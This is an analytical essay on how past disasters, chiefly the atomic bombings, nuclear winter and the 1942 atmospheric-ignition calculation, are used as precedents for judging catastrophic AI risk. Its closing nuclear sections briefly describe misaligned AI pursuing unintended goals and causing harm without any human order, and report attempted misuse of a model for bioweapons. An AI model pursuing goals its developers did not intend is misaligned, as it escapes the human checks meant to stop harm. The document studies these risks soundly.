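# Historical precedents for catastrophic technological risk, including AI

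## How past disasters are used to judge a new technology

People who argue about the dangers of a new technology often compare it with past disasters. They treat these precedents as evidence about the technology or as a standard for judging it. In the debate over artificial intelligence (AI), the usual precedents are the atomic bomb, the Holocaust, industrial accidents such as those at Chernobyl and Bhopal, pandemics, the conquest of one society by another, and slow harms such as lead poisoning from petrol. People rely on these precedents because they have to reason about a danger that nobody has yet seen at full scale.

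The best-known comparison is the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published on 30 May 2023. It says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ...". The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the leading AI developers, also signed, but Meta's leaders did not.

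The signatories set a priority by naming two dangers that readers already took seriously and putting AI beside them. Their sentence contains no probability, no number of deaths and no account of how AI would kill anyone. They kept it short because, according to the preamble, people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a succinct text would open up discussion and make it widely known how many experts were worried.

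Comparisons of AI with pandemics and with nuclear war rest on different kinds of evidence. Pandemics have repeatedly killed millions of people, but there has never been a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons, so the comparison with nuclear war relies largely on a forecast. Critics at the time objected on other grounds. TechTarget reported that some wanted society to deal first with the bias that AI systems already show. The comparison with nuclear war does not answer this objection, because a smaller danger that is certain can deserve more money and attention than an enormous one that is not.

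### Four uses of a precedent

In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, also used the precedents of pandemics and nuclear war to argue for action on AI. He said the public had paid no attention to pandemics before COVID-19, so it was not too early to set up institutions for AI. He added that the world had successfully cooperated to reduce the risks of nuclear war, and that AI needed the same level of effort. These claims are about what to do rather than how large the risk is, so they need different evidence.

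People debating a new technology use precedents for four purposes, often without distinguishing them. One is to show how large a harm could be, as the 2023 sentence does. Another is to show how a harm could come about. People who cite the small Spanish forces that overthrew the Aztec and Inca empires, for example, usually want to show how a few people with certain advantages took control of many.

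A precedent can also mark something that must never happen, or that a decent government must never do. *A Framework for Foresight* (Donato, 2024) recounts such a case from the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. President Kennedy's advisers were considering a sudden air strike on Cuba, and the comparison with Japan's surprise attack on Pearl Harbor helped persuade Kennedy against it. The comparison served as a moral limit rather than a way to predict whether the strike would succeed.

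The last purpose is to suggest a remedy. Proposals for an international AI body are often modelled on an existing organisation, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, or CERN, the European physics laboratory. Matthijs Maas (2023) points out in *AI is Like…* that each model tacitly compares AI to whatever the organisation was set up to handle. A person who asks for an "IAEA for AI" assumes that AI is something inspectors can find and count.

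A precedent such as nuclear technology can serve one of these purposes well and another badly. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) argues that AI resembles nuclear technology in its consequences. Both could fail in catastrophic and irreversible ways, and both are dual-use, meaning they can serve peaceful or harmful ends. The comparison is a weaker guide to remedies. Nuclear fission requires rare materials and complex infrastructure, whereas an AI model spreads cheaply once its developer releases the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Makrehchi argues that treaties worked for arms control but may be too slow for AI.

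That conclusion probably needs qualifying, because the nuclear precedent may hold for part of the problem. According to Makrehchi's own paper, a few large producers still dominate the making of advanced AI because of economies of scale. The paper also recommends tracking computing power and controlling exports. Inspectors might therefore be able to measure the computing power that firms use to train large models, even if they could do little about copies already in circulation.

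### Catastrophe, extinction and the reference class

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of death or damage on a worldwide scale, from which recovery may be possible. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would meet the second definition even if everyone survived. Legislators and companies usually use a much lower threshold for catastrophic harm than either definition. The Black Death of 1347–1351 comes close to the first definition, since it killed a large share of the population wherever it spread and the survivors rebuilt. Nothing in recorded history meets the second for humanity as a whole. The 2023 sentence does not make this distinction. It refers to extinction from AI, then names two kinds of event whose worst recorded instances left most people alive.

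People can also use precedents to estimate how likely a disaster is. They choose a reference class, which is a set of past cases they think the new case belongs to, and find the base rate, which is how often a given outcome occurred in that set. The estimate depends largely on which class they choose. AI could belong with general-purpose technologies, such as steam engines and electricity, which people use across most of the economy. It could also belong with weapons of mass destruction, or with cases in which a more capable group arrived in the territory of a less capable one. Each class has its own base rate, and no statistical rule determines which class is right.

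Makrehchi's paper, for example, lists seven great upheavals: writing, the printing press, the Black Death, the Columbian Exchange, the Industrial Revolution, nuclear weapons and the internet. It concludes that none of them was a true singularity, a rupture so complete that existing laws, trends and methods of government stop working. Societies eventually absorbed each one into new institutions.

This is reassuring only up to a point. Seven cases is a small sample. If every upheaval of this kind carried a one-in-ten chance of permanent ruin, seven in a row would still pass without ruin almost half the time (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). The list also suffers from a selection effect, because nobody would remain to write about an upheaval that had ended in extinction. And the Columbian Exchange, the movement of people, crops, animals and diseases across the Atlantic after 1492, looks like successful adaptation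 mainly from the perspective of those whose states and markets survived it, which excludes many peoples of the Americas.

### A test for an analogy

An argument from precedent starts from resemblances between a past case and a new one, and infers that the new case may share some further feature of the past one, such as a disaster. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives several reasons why counting the resemblances is a poor way to judge such an argument. One is that many resemblances have no bearing on the conclusion. The philosopher Peter Achinstein noted that the relation "has the same colour as" among swans has the same logical properties as "is congruent with" among line segments. Swans of one colour gather in groups, but it would be absurd to infer that congruent line segments do.

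A resemblance can even count against the conclusion. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which makes it somewhat more plausible that simple life could exist on Mars. Mars is very cold today, so it resembles Antarctica more closely than it did 3.5 billion years ago, when it was warmer. Yet ancient Mars is the better candidate for life, because cold hinders life and the Antarctic microbes survive in spite of it. It is easy to make the same mistake with disasters by treating a feature that two technologies share as a sign of danger when that feature kept the earlier disaster small.

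A better test starts from causes. It draws on the philosophers Mary Hesse, who asked for a causal link between the known resemblances and the predicted one, and Paul Bartha, who asked for a clear connection in the past case and no critical difference in the new one. In practice there are two steps:

1. List the features that produced the past outcome, and explain how they produced it.
2. Ask whether the new case shares those features, and whether it has some other feature that would break the connection.

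British judges reason in much this way. In *Donoghue v. Stevenson* (1932), the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a customer who fell ill from a bottle of ginger beer with a dead snail in it, because the maker could foresee the harm and the customer had no chance to examine the contents. A court later applied the principle to a very different object, a lift that collapsed because an engineering firm had repaired it negligently. The principle did not cover a workman injured by a defective crane, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about its defects.

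The test also applies to arguments about AI. People who favour the open release of AI research sometimes appeal to computer security, where publishing a flaw has traditionally helped defenders more than attackers because programmers could patch it once they knew of it. As Maas observes, the weaknesses that AI exploits may be social, and these can be much harder to fix, or impossible. For example, no software update will remove people's readiness to trust a familiar voice. In such cases the precedent gives little support to open release, even though both computer security and AI involve software.

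Historians who advise governments use a rougher procedure. In their 1986 book *Thinking in Time*, Richard Neustadt and Ernest May told decision-makers to write down what they knew, what was unclear and what they were presuming, and then to list the likenesses and differences between past and present. Donato reports that May wanted at least three of each before anyone relied on a comparison. This slows people down, which has some value in a crisis, but three irrelevant likenesses would satisfy the rule. Neustadt and May also told decision-makers to ask what new evidence would change their minds about a presumption, which is more demanding.

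Writing the comparison out also exposes its assumptions, which may be defensible but are much harder to defend once stated. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* illustrates this with the war in Ukraine. Someone who calls a proposed settlement "another Munich", after the 1938 agreement that handed part of Czechoslovakia to Nazi Germany, is claiming that the two situations share the factors that decide the outcome. They are also claiming that the differences do not matter, including the fact that Nazi Germany had no nuclear weapons.

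A precedent can pass the causal test without showing that a disaster is probable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes between showing that an idea deserves investigation and showing that it has a particular degree of probability, either of which an analogy might do. Most disaster precedents can at best show that an idea deserves investigation. The Spanish conquests may be a reason to study whether a far more capable AI could take control away from people, but they can't be used to calculate the probability. The causal test also doesn't settle moral limits. Kennedy's advisers had to judge whether a surprise attack by the United States would be the same kind of wrong as the attack on Pearl Harbor, which they could not do by listing causes.

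### The range of comparisons

Few of the things people compare AI with are disasters. Maas collected 55 analogies from expert, political and public debate and sorted them into five groups. The table gives one example from each group.

| Group | Subject of the analogies | Example | What the example brings to policymakers' attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essence | What AI is | Black box | Opacity, loss of human control, lack of accountability |
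| Operation | How AI works | Complex adaptive system | Unpredictable effects and accidents that arise from complexity itself |
| Relation | How people relate to AI | Animal | Legal liability, protection against abusive treatment |
| Function | How people use AI | Nuclear weapons | Races between states, global proliferation |
| Impact | Unintended effects of AI | Societal pollutant | Damage to the reliability of online information |

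The group on function also includes electricity, which raises questions about economic growth and inequality, whereas nuclear weapons raise questions about arms races. The comparison an official starts from will probably affect which experts they consult and which laws they turn to. Rival analogies with asbestos and genetically modified organisms also significantly influenced early debates about nanotechnology. Maas cites experimental evidence that such framings shift people's policy choices, though they do not dictate them. Making Science Public (2025), a blog that compiled a list of AI metaphors in August 2024, found just over a year later that the favoured ones had already changed.

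Maas thinks a metaphor cannot strictly be wrong, only more or less suitable for a given purpose. That seems right for metaphors like "black box" or "animal", but it is too lenient for a precedent used to make a prediction. If someone argues that AI will spread as slowly as nuclear weapons did, and it spreads faster, the argument was wrong.

AI systems have done harm, but none has caused a catastrophe on the scale that the 2023 signatories feared. None has killed as many people as a pandemic or threatened human survival. There is therefore no direct base rate, and people on every side have to argue from other cases. The lack of a precedent proves little by itself, since no atomic bomb had destroyed a city before August 1945 either.

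In 1749, Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory. Metal points attracted the fluid, so he suggested that they would attract lightning too, and wrote, "Let the experiment be made." Nobody can run such an experiment for human extinction and record the result, but researchers can check some of the assumptions behind a comparison. Makrehchi proposes watching whether simple trends still predict what AI models can do, whether the systems improve their own training without human oversight, and whether harm grows faster than the audits and incident reports meant to contain it. Such findings could show that a comparison no longer fits, though they could not prove that AI will follow the course of any earlier technology.

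## Hiroshima and Nagasaki as the measure of destructive power

On 6 August 1945 the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima, Japan, and three days later another on Nagasaki. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since. Writers still measure large explosions against the Hiroshima bomb, and people who want to convey how dangerous AI could become often start with the two bombings.

The planners of the attacks also wanted to measure the bomb's effects. The Manhattan Engineer District, the US Army unit in charge of the bomb, set out its criteria for choosing targets in *The Atomic Bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki* (1946). The first target was to be relatively untouched by earlier bombing, so that investigators could tell what damage a single bomb had done. After the attacks, the unit concluded that its findings would allow a reasonably accurate prediction of blast damage in any other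 city.

### The number of dead

The US Department of Energy's *The Atomic Bombing of Hiroshima* puts the bomb's yield at 15 kilotons, the energy of 15,000 tons of TNT. Within minutes, nine out of ten people within half a mile of the explosion were dead. Small fires then merged into a firestorm that burned 4.4 square miles and killed most of those who could not walk away. Days later, patients who had seemed to be recovering began to die of radiation sickness, and these deaths peaked three to four weeks after the attack.

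In 1946 the Manhattan Engineer District counted 66,000 dead in Hiroshima and 39,000 in Nagasaki. Later estimates are much higher. The Radiation Effects Research Foundation, which studies the health of the survivors, estimates in its *Frequently Asked Questions about the Atomic-bomb Survivor Research Program* that 90,000 to 166,000 people died in Hiroshima and 60,000 to 80,000 in Nagasaki within the first two to four months. The combined total is 150,000 to 246,000.

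Estimates of the deaths at Hiroshima vary widely, partly because nobody knows how many people were in the city on the morning of the bombing. American investigators in 1946 used a figure of about 255,000, based on ration registers, and admitted that their allowance for extra workers and troops might be inaccurate. The City of Hiroshima now uses about 350,000, which includes soldiers, people from nearby towns who had come to demolish buildings, and people from Korea, Taiwan and China, some of them conscripted labourers. The bomb also destroyed military personnel records and, as the Radiation Effects Research Foundation points out, killed entire families, leaving nobody to report their deaths.

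The city of Hiroshima estimates that the atomic bomb had killed roughly 140,000 people there by the end of 1945. According to the Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *Why don't we know the exact death toll from the bombing?* (2018), experts produced this estimate in 1976, with a margin of 10,000 either way, for the city's appeal to the United Nations to abolish nuclear weapons. By 2006, a project to identify the victims had the names of 88,979 people who died before 1946, so at least 40,000 of the dead remained unnamed.

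Another figure for Hiroshima, 200,000 deaths, deserves more suspicion. City officials reached it in 1953 by taking an estimated population of 420,000, subtracting the 158,000 people they could confirm were alive five years after the bombing, and adjusting the result. The Department of Energy attributes the increase after 1945 to cancer and other long-term effects, but cancer can hardly account for much of it. RERF estimates that radiation caused about 1,900 cancers among survivors of both cities up to 2000. Its records miss the first years after the bombing, but they are unlikely to be missing tens of thousands of deaths.

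Explosive power is a poor guide to deaths. American investigators found signs of a stronger blast in Nagasaki than in Hiroshima, yet fewer people died in Nagasaki because hills sheltered much of the city and its irregular shape prevented a firestorm. Scaling Hiroshima's death toll by the size of a newer bomb ignores the terrain, the buildings and the number of people in the target area.

### From a city to the species

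Some writers feared for all of humanity from the start. *This AI Panic Is Nothing New*, published in The Nation in September 2026, draws on the American magazine's archive. Freda Kirchwey, its editor in 1945, argued days after Hiroshima that humanity would sooner or later destroy itself unless an international body took control of the bomb. That November, the chemist Benjamin Harrow wrote in the magazine that atomic energy, pushed the wrong way, "may well mean the end of this planet". But the United States had only a handful of bombs at the time, each able to wreck one city, and it was not obvious how they could wipe out humanity.

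The hydrogen bomb made the fear more concrete. An atomic bomb splits heavy atoms, and a hydrogen bomb uses such an explosion to force atoms of heavy hydrogen together, which releases far more energy. The table compares the Hiroshima bomb with three tests, using the yields in Carr (2015), *Thermonuclear Explosions*. Some accounts give the last test's yield as 50 megatons (a megaton is 1,000 kilotons).

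| Explosion | Year | Yield | Energy (Hiroshima = 1) | Approximate blast radius (Hiroshima = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima | 1945 | 15 kilotons | 1 | 1 |
| Mike (US) | 1952 | 10.4 megatons | 690 | 9 |
| Castle Bravo (US) | 1954 | 15 megatons | 1,000 | 10 |
| Tsar Bomba (Soviet) | 1961 | 55 megatons | 3,700 | 15 |

The values in the last column are much smaller than those in the column before it because the radius of destruction grows roughly with the cube root of the energy. A bomb with a thousand times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb therefore flattens buildings ten times as far away, over a hundred times the area. The Hiroshima blast destroyed nearly everything within a mile, so the larger bomb would do the same within about ten miles. That is enough to destroy any large city, but no country could afford enough of these bombs to cover the inhabited world.

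The Hiroshima bomb exploded 600 metres up, and American investigators found that lasting radioactivity had killed nobody. By contrast, Castle Bravo, which the United States set off at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, spread radioactive dust over a wide area and contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell made this danger the centre of a public appeal, *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955), which Albert Einstein and nine other scientists also signed. The appeal led to the creation of Pugwash, an organisation of scientists.

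The Russell-Einstein Manifesto of 1955 said the public still thought of nuclear war as the obliteration of cities. It called the loss of London, New York and Moscow "one of the minor disasters that would have to be faced", since the world might recover within a few centuries. But a war with many hydrogen bombs "might quite possibly put an end to the human race", because nobody knew how far the radioactive dust would spread. The signatories had heard that a bomb 2,500 times as powerful as Hiroshima's could now be built. No test had come near that power by then, but a Soviet test exceeded it in 1961.

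The Russell-Einstein Manifesto reported that the experts it cited considered the worst outcome possible but not certain, and that "the men who know most are the most gloomy". Fallout has since turned out to be less likely to cause extinction than the manifesto suggested, and the main concern is now smoke from burning cities.

In the 1980s, scientists raised the concern that burning cities would send soot into the upper atmosphere, where it would block sunlight for years, as the US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) recalls. Temperatures would fall and crops would fail far from any target. In models of this "nuclear winter", most deaths come from famine. More than about 5 million tonnes of soot would cause mass food shortages in almost every country, and neither livestock nor fishing could make up for the lost crops.

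The 2025 review *Extinction of the human species* reports an estimate by Xia and colleagues that over 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and over 5 billion after one between Russia and the United States. The second figure is more than 20,000 times the combined death toll of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Reisner and colleagues, however, expect fires to produce less soot and spread it less widely, with milder effects. In a study Congress requested in 2021, the National Academies attribute much of the uncertainty to the fires and their smoke, and much of the rest to how people would respond. Ross's *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (2025) describes scientists as still divided after the study's publication.

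Even under the higher estimate, about 3 billion people would survive, and according to the review, nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly. So people who compare AI to nuclear war as an extinction risk are comparing it to a danger that, on current evidence, probably would not cause extinction.

### Putting a number on unacceptable damage

While Russell was appealing for the abolition of war, Herman Kahn was studying how much damage a country could survive. Kahn was a strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force. A table in his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War* listed possible outcomes for the United States, from 2 million dead and one year of economic recovery to 160 million dead and 100 years of recovery. He called these outcomes tragic but distinguishable. He argued that a government that treats every nuclear war as the end of the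 world will not bother to prevent the worst kind.

Herman Kahn claimed that a nuclear war would not rule out "normal and happy lives for the majority of survivors and their descendants". Common Dreams, a progressive American news site, quotes at length from a review by the science writer James Newman, who asked whether Kahn really existed. "No one could think like this," Newman wrote, and he called the book "a moral tract on mass murder".

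Newman's disgust does not refute Kahn's arithmetic, because twenty million deaths are better than a hundred million and somebody has to plan for the difference. The better objection is that the arithmetic was incomplete. Kahn wrote more than twenty years before scientists described nuclear winter, so he assumed that survivors would live in a damaged country with a normal climate. His precise table omitted the mechanism that, if Xia and colleagues are right, would kill more people than everything he had counted. But Newman did see a problem that this objection misses, which is that once planners had a table entry for 40 million dead, they could more easily discuss those deaths as a loss they might accept.

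Robert McNamara, US Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968, wanted a way to say how many missiles were enough, because the armed services kept asking for more. He adopted the standard of "assured destruction", the ability to absorb a Soviet surprise attack and still inflict unacceptable damage in return. In 1965 he defined this damage as killing a quarter to a third of the Soviet population and destroying about two-thirds of its industry. By 1968 he had lowered it to killing between a fifth and a quarter of the population, or roughly 50 to 60 million people, and destroying half of industry.

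The number came largely from diminishing returns. McNamara's analysts calculated that 400 one-megaton warheads would kill about 30 per cent of the Soviet population and destroy about three-quarters of its industry. Another 400 would raise the deaths to about 39 per cent but add almost nothing to the industrial damage, because the first 400 would already have hit the best targets. This was a sensible way to limit a budget, but it is weak evidence of what Soviet leaders would have found unbearable. The Soviet Union had lost about 27 million people in the Second World War, around one in seven, without surrendering.

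A severity threshold is the amount of harm at which an event counts as catastrophic under a law or policy. It is usually a level of harm that people must prevent, but McNamara's was a level that American forces had to be able to inflict. In both cases, the exact figure depends a good deal on what the people who set it needed it for.

### The bomb in the AI debate of 2025 and 2026

Comparisons with nuclear weapons now come from AI's investors and developers as well as its opponents. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed that rival states deter one another by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction. Common Dreams quotes Microsoft co-founder Bill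 Gates as warning that AI "makes nuclear weapons look like nothing".

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon left the AI developer Anthropic to speak publicly, and the science magazine Nautilus collected the warnings that followed. Coxon wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all" before 2030. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, whose job is to check that its models do what their developers intend, agreed and put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10 per cent. He added, "We do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence," meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, put the chance that everyone dies as a result of superintelligence at about 50 per cent.

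None of these messages, as quoted in Nautilus, mentions the bomb. The magazine made the comparison by calling this the researchers' "Oppenheimer moment", after J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. The comparison is understandable, but whether the researchers' claims about AI are true does not depend on the history of nuclear weapons.

The Common Dreams essay, which is hostile to the industry, compares the heads of the AI companies to a different figure from the period, calling them "the Herman Kahns of our time". The comparison is weak in one respect, because Kahn argued that people could survive nuclear war, while several AI developers say that AI might leave no survivors. It is more apt as a criticism of their conduct. The essay quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world,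 but that in the meantime "there will be great companies created with serious machine learning". Both men named an enormous loss in a tone that suggested work should go on as usual, and Newman's complaint about Kahn also applies to Altman.

### Where the comparison holds

The argument from scale is the most common and the least secure. Hubinger's one-in-ten chance, which is a personal judgement, implies an expected loss of around 800 million lives, many times the toll of any recorded war. Critics can check each step of an estimate of famine after a nuclear war, as Reisner and colleagues do when they dispute the amount of soot. They have no similar steps to check for a figure of 10 or 50 per cent, and Irving doesn't expect his uncertainty to shrink much before the outcome is known. The comparison with the bomb assumes that AI could do harm on this scale and gives no separate reason to believe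 it.

Warnings from the builders are better evidence, because insiders know the technology and often have something to lose by speaking. In June 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard, who had helped to start the American bomb programme, joined James Franck and Glenn Seaborg in urging the government to demonstrate the weapon in an uninhabited place before using it on Japan. Szilard later gathered at least 70 signatures from project scientists for a petition that never reached President Truman. Drake Thomas, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, said he would gladly destroy the value of his shares for a 1 per cent better chance of survival.

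Still, Szilard and the AI researchers were warning about different things. By June 1945 the bomb's makers put its chance of working above 90 per cent, so Szilard had a good idea of what it would do and was arguing about whether to use it. Hubinger and Irving are predicting the behaviour of systems that nobody has built. Working on today's models must help with that, though it is hard to say how much. The 1955 claim that those who know most are the gloomiest is also not a reliable rule, since Kahn, a physicist who knew a great deal about nuclear weapons, was notably optimistic.

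Nuclear technology and AI are also both dual-use. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) lists this as a similarity but shows that it works differently in the two cases. A country can run nuclear power stations without enriching uranium to the level a bomb needs, so enriching it that far is a visible step beyond peaceful use. (The paper treats extracting plutonium from spent fuel as a similar step, which goes too far, since France does it for civil reactors.) AI has no such step. A system that helps chemists design a drug could use the same abilities to help a terrorist make a nerve agent, perhaps by answering much the same questions. On this point, the comparison with nuclear technology understates the difficulty with AI.

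### Where it breaks down

The bomb's designers could calculate roughly what would happen, and physicists could check on paper the 1942 fear that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. AI developers have no theory for working out in advance what a larger model will be able to do or what it will try to do. Still, people tend to exaggerate how well anyone understood the bomb. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* recounts that the designers of that device expected five to six megatons and got fifteen, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would play almost no part in the reaction. The consequences of a nuclear war were also less well understood than the physics of the explosion. Nuclear winter, the most lethal effect in current models, went largely unstudied for nearly four decades after Hiroshima.

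If anything, that record makes ignorance about AI more worrying. People who understood their device well misjudged its power by a factor of nearly three and failed to foresee its worst effect. Developers who understand their systems less well have no reason to expect smaller surprises, though the danger could also turn out to be smaller than Hubinger thinks.

Hiroshima proved in August 1945 that one bomb could destroy a city, whereas AI's destructive power is still disputed. Klyman and Piliero list as one difference between AI and nuclear weapons that AI has not yet caused mass deaths, which remains true. They hope that governments will act before AI causes a comparable disaster. The lack of such an event should lower confidence in any particular account of how AI would kill people, but it does not show that AI is harmless.

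A bomb has one purpose, and the world loses nothing when it stays in storage. AI is a general-purpose technology, so limits on a dangerous ability may also remove useful ones. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within months of its release in 2022, while nuclear weapons have been used in war only twice. This difference also changes how harm is likely to arise. The danger from a bomb is concentrated in a few decisions, but an AI system makes vast numbers of small ones in ordinary use and may do damage during a task that nobody thought was dangerous.

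The final difference is that people decide whether to use nuclear weapons, as they did at Hiroshima. The writer in The Nation observes that throughout the Cold War somebody had to give the order, and that on a few important occasions somebody refused. Many AI researchers fear misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. A misaligned system may cause harm without anyone giving an order that another person could refuse.

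Deliberate use is also a danger with AI. According to Nautilus, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had disrupted efforts by foreign military laboratories to use its Claude model to develop biological weapons. Hiroshima is a fairly good precedent for that kind of misuse, where a state or group decides to kill and the technology makes it easier. False alarms are a better nuclear comparison for misalignment. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles that did not exist, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report to be an error. Petrov stood between the system's output and the weapons, and a developer that lets an AI system act without review removes that human check.

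### Sudden attack or slow winter

In *Today's AI Threat*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in February 2024, Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack accepted the nuclear comparison but objected to likening AI to the sudden effects of a nuclear attack. They argued that this picture dates from the early Cold War and encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. They preferred to see AI as a disruption of global systems, closer to the uncertain, spreading effects of a nuclear winter. Their examples were disinformation, political polarisation through social media algorithms, and synthetic images and text that weaken a shared sense of reality.

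In a nuclear winter, most of the victims live far from the explosions and die because a system they rely on, the food supply, has failed. Researchers have to trace the harm through several stages, each with its own uncertainty. AI could plausibly hurt people in the same indirect way. Comparing AI with nuclear winter also lets researchers consider degrees of damage, rather than only whether humanity goes extinct.

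The nuclear winter analogy, however, does poorly on the causal test. Nuclear winter would start with an unmistakable event, a war that burns cities and sends soot into the upper atmosphere. The harms that Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack describe have no such beginning and build up through years of ordinary use, much as pollution does. Nuclear winter isn't especially slow either, since crops could fail within the first year. Nobody can remove the soot once it reaches the upper atmosphere, whereas voters, courts and companies can respond to disinformation while it is spreading.

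The two also differ in how well they can be measured. Modellers can estimate how much food would be lost for a given amount of soot, and their critics can dispute the estimate. Nobody has a comparable figure for how much distrust would make a society fail, or how many people would die if it did. By choosing nuclear winter as the comparison, the two writers make these harms seem as serious as a famine that could kill billions, though they have not connected the harms to any deaths. The harms may well deserve urgent attention, but they need their own evidence.

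Nuclear winter is a closer match than Hiroshima and Nagasaki for one kind of AI disaster. Suppose someone used AI to shut down a large region's electricity supply for several weeks. The attack itself might kill few people. Most of the deaths would come later, as water pumps stopped, hospitals ran out of fuel and food spoiled in warehouses. As in a nuclear winter, a sudden event would start a chain of failures, with many victims far from the original target. Researchers could estimate parts of that chain in advance, beginning with how many days a city's hospitals can run on their own generators.

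## The 1942 fear that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, some of the physicists planning the atomic bomb considered whether a single explosion could kill everyone on Earth. J. Robert Oppenheimer had gathered a small group at the University of California, Berkeley, to work out how a bomb might function. One of them, Edward Teller, was already thinking about using the heat of an atomic explosion to set off a hydrogen bomb, and he asked what the same heat would do to the air. Most of the atmosphere is nitrogen, and nitrogen nuclei release energy when they fuse. If the explosion fused some of them, that energy might heat the surrounding air enough to fuse more, and the reaction might spread around the planet.

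Oppenheimer was worried enough to take a train to see Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that the two men talked at Compton's holiday home in Michigan and concluded that they needed more experiments. Meanwhile Hans Bethe, who had worked out how fusion powers the Sun, did his own calculation. In a 1991 interview published in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (Horgan, 2023), Bethe recalled finding the reaction "just incredibly unlikely" and said that Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed with him. But nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists could not rule out ignition from data.

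### Energy produced and energy lost

The best-known version of the calculation dates from August 1946, a year after the first bomb test. Teller wrote it at Los Alamos with Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin, and the government kept it secret until the 1970s. A fire spreads only if it produces heat faster than it loses it, and the three men asked whether burning nitrogen could do so. Wherever the physics was uncertain, they chose the assumption that made the danger look greater. Their argument ran as follows:

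1. Two nitrogen nuclei can fuse and break up into a magnesium nucleus and a helium nucleus. This releases up to 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), and the authors assumed that every fusion released the full amount.
2. Having no measurements, they assumed that nuclei fused whenever they touched. They also tried a milder assumption, in which electrical repulsion kept most of the slower nuclei apart.
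3. Hot nuclei pass energy to electrons, which give off X-rays as they swerve past other nuclei. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so the energy escapes.
4. At each temperature, the authors divided the rate of energy loss by the rate of energy production. They called the result the safety factor. If it is above 1, the reaction dies out.

Each nitrogen nucleus produces energy at the rate ½n⟨σv⟩Q. The symbol n is the number of nuclei per unit volume, σ is the target area that one nucleus presents to another, v is their relative speed, the brackets mark an average over all collisions, and Q is the 17.7 MeV released by each reaction.

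The safety factor was in the thousands at lower temperatures and shrank as the air got hotter, but it never fell to 1. The historian Alex Wellerstein, whose comments Horgan added to the interview, puts its lowest value at about 1.6, which the authors found uncomfortably small. That minimum was at around 10 MeV, or roughly 100 billion degrees. Wiescher and Langanke note that bombs heat the air to only a few million degrees, tens of thousands of times less.

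The fireball would also have been far too small. The helium nuclei travel about 57 metres through air before they lose their energy, so they would escape from a smaller fireball. Heating a sphere of that radius to 100 billion degrees would take more energy than the complete fission of a million kilograms of bomb fuel would release. About one kilogram underwent fission in Trinity, the first test.

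Konopinski, Marvin and Teller still could not exclude "some other less simple mode of burning", and they warned that even a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres might contaminate the atmosphere worldwide. They ended by calling further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

In 1951, before the first hydrogen bomb test, Teller asked Gregory Breit's group to repeat the analysis from first principles, and the group reached essentially the same conclusion. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the reaction and found fusion less likely than the 1946 report had assumed. In the 1970s, scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory calculated that igniting the Earth would require a bomb vastly larger than any ever built and twenty times as much heavy hydrogen as the oceans contain.

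Even good nuclear physicists could make large errors, as they did with Castle Bravo, which was at least two and a half times as powerful as they expected. An error of that size would have exceeded a safety factor of 1.6, but it would have made little difference to the gap between a few million degrees and 100 billion degrees, which was the main reason for confidence.

### Compton's three in a million

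The most famous number from the episode comes from an interview with Compton and does not appear in the calculation. The novelist Pearl Buck published the interview in 1959 in *The American Weekly*, a newspaper supplement. She reported that he would have halted the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the scientists' figure came out slightly lower. She also quoted him as saying that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. Refusing to run any such risk is hard to reconcile with setting a limit that permits a small one.

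Bethe thought Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. The science writer Philip Ball also points out in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* that many of the remarks Buck attributes to Compton repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word, so it is unclear how much of the interview took place. When the physicist H. C. Dudley revived the story in 1975, Bethe replied, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible."

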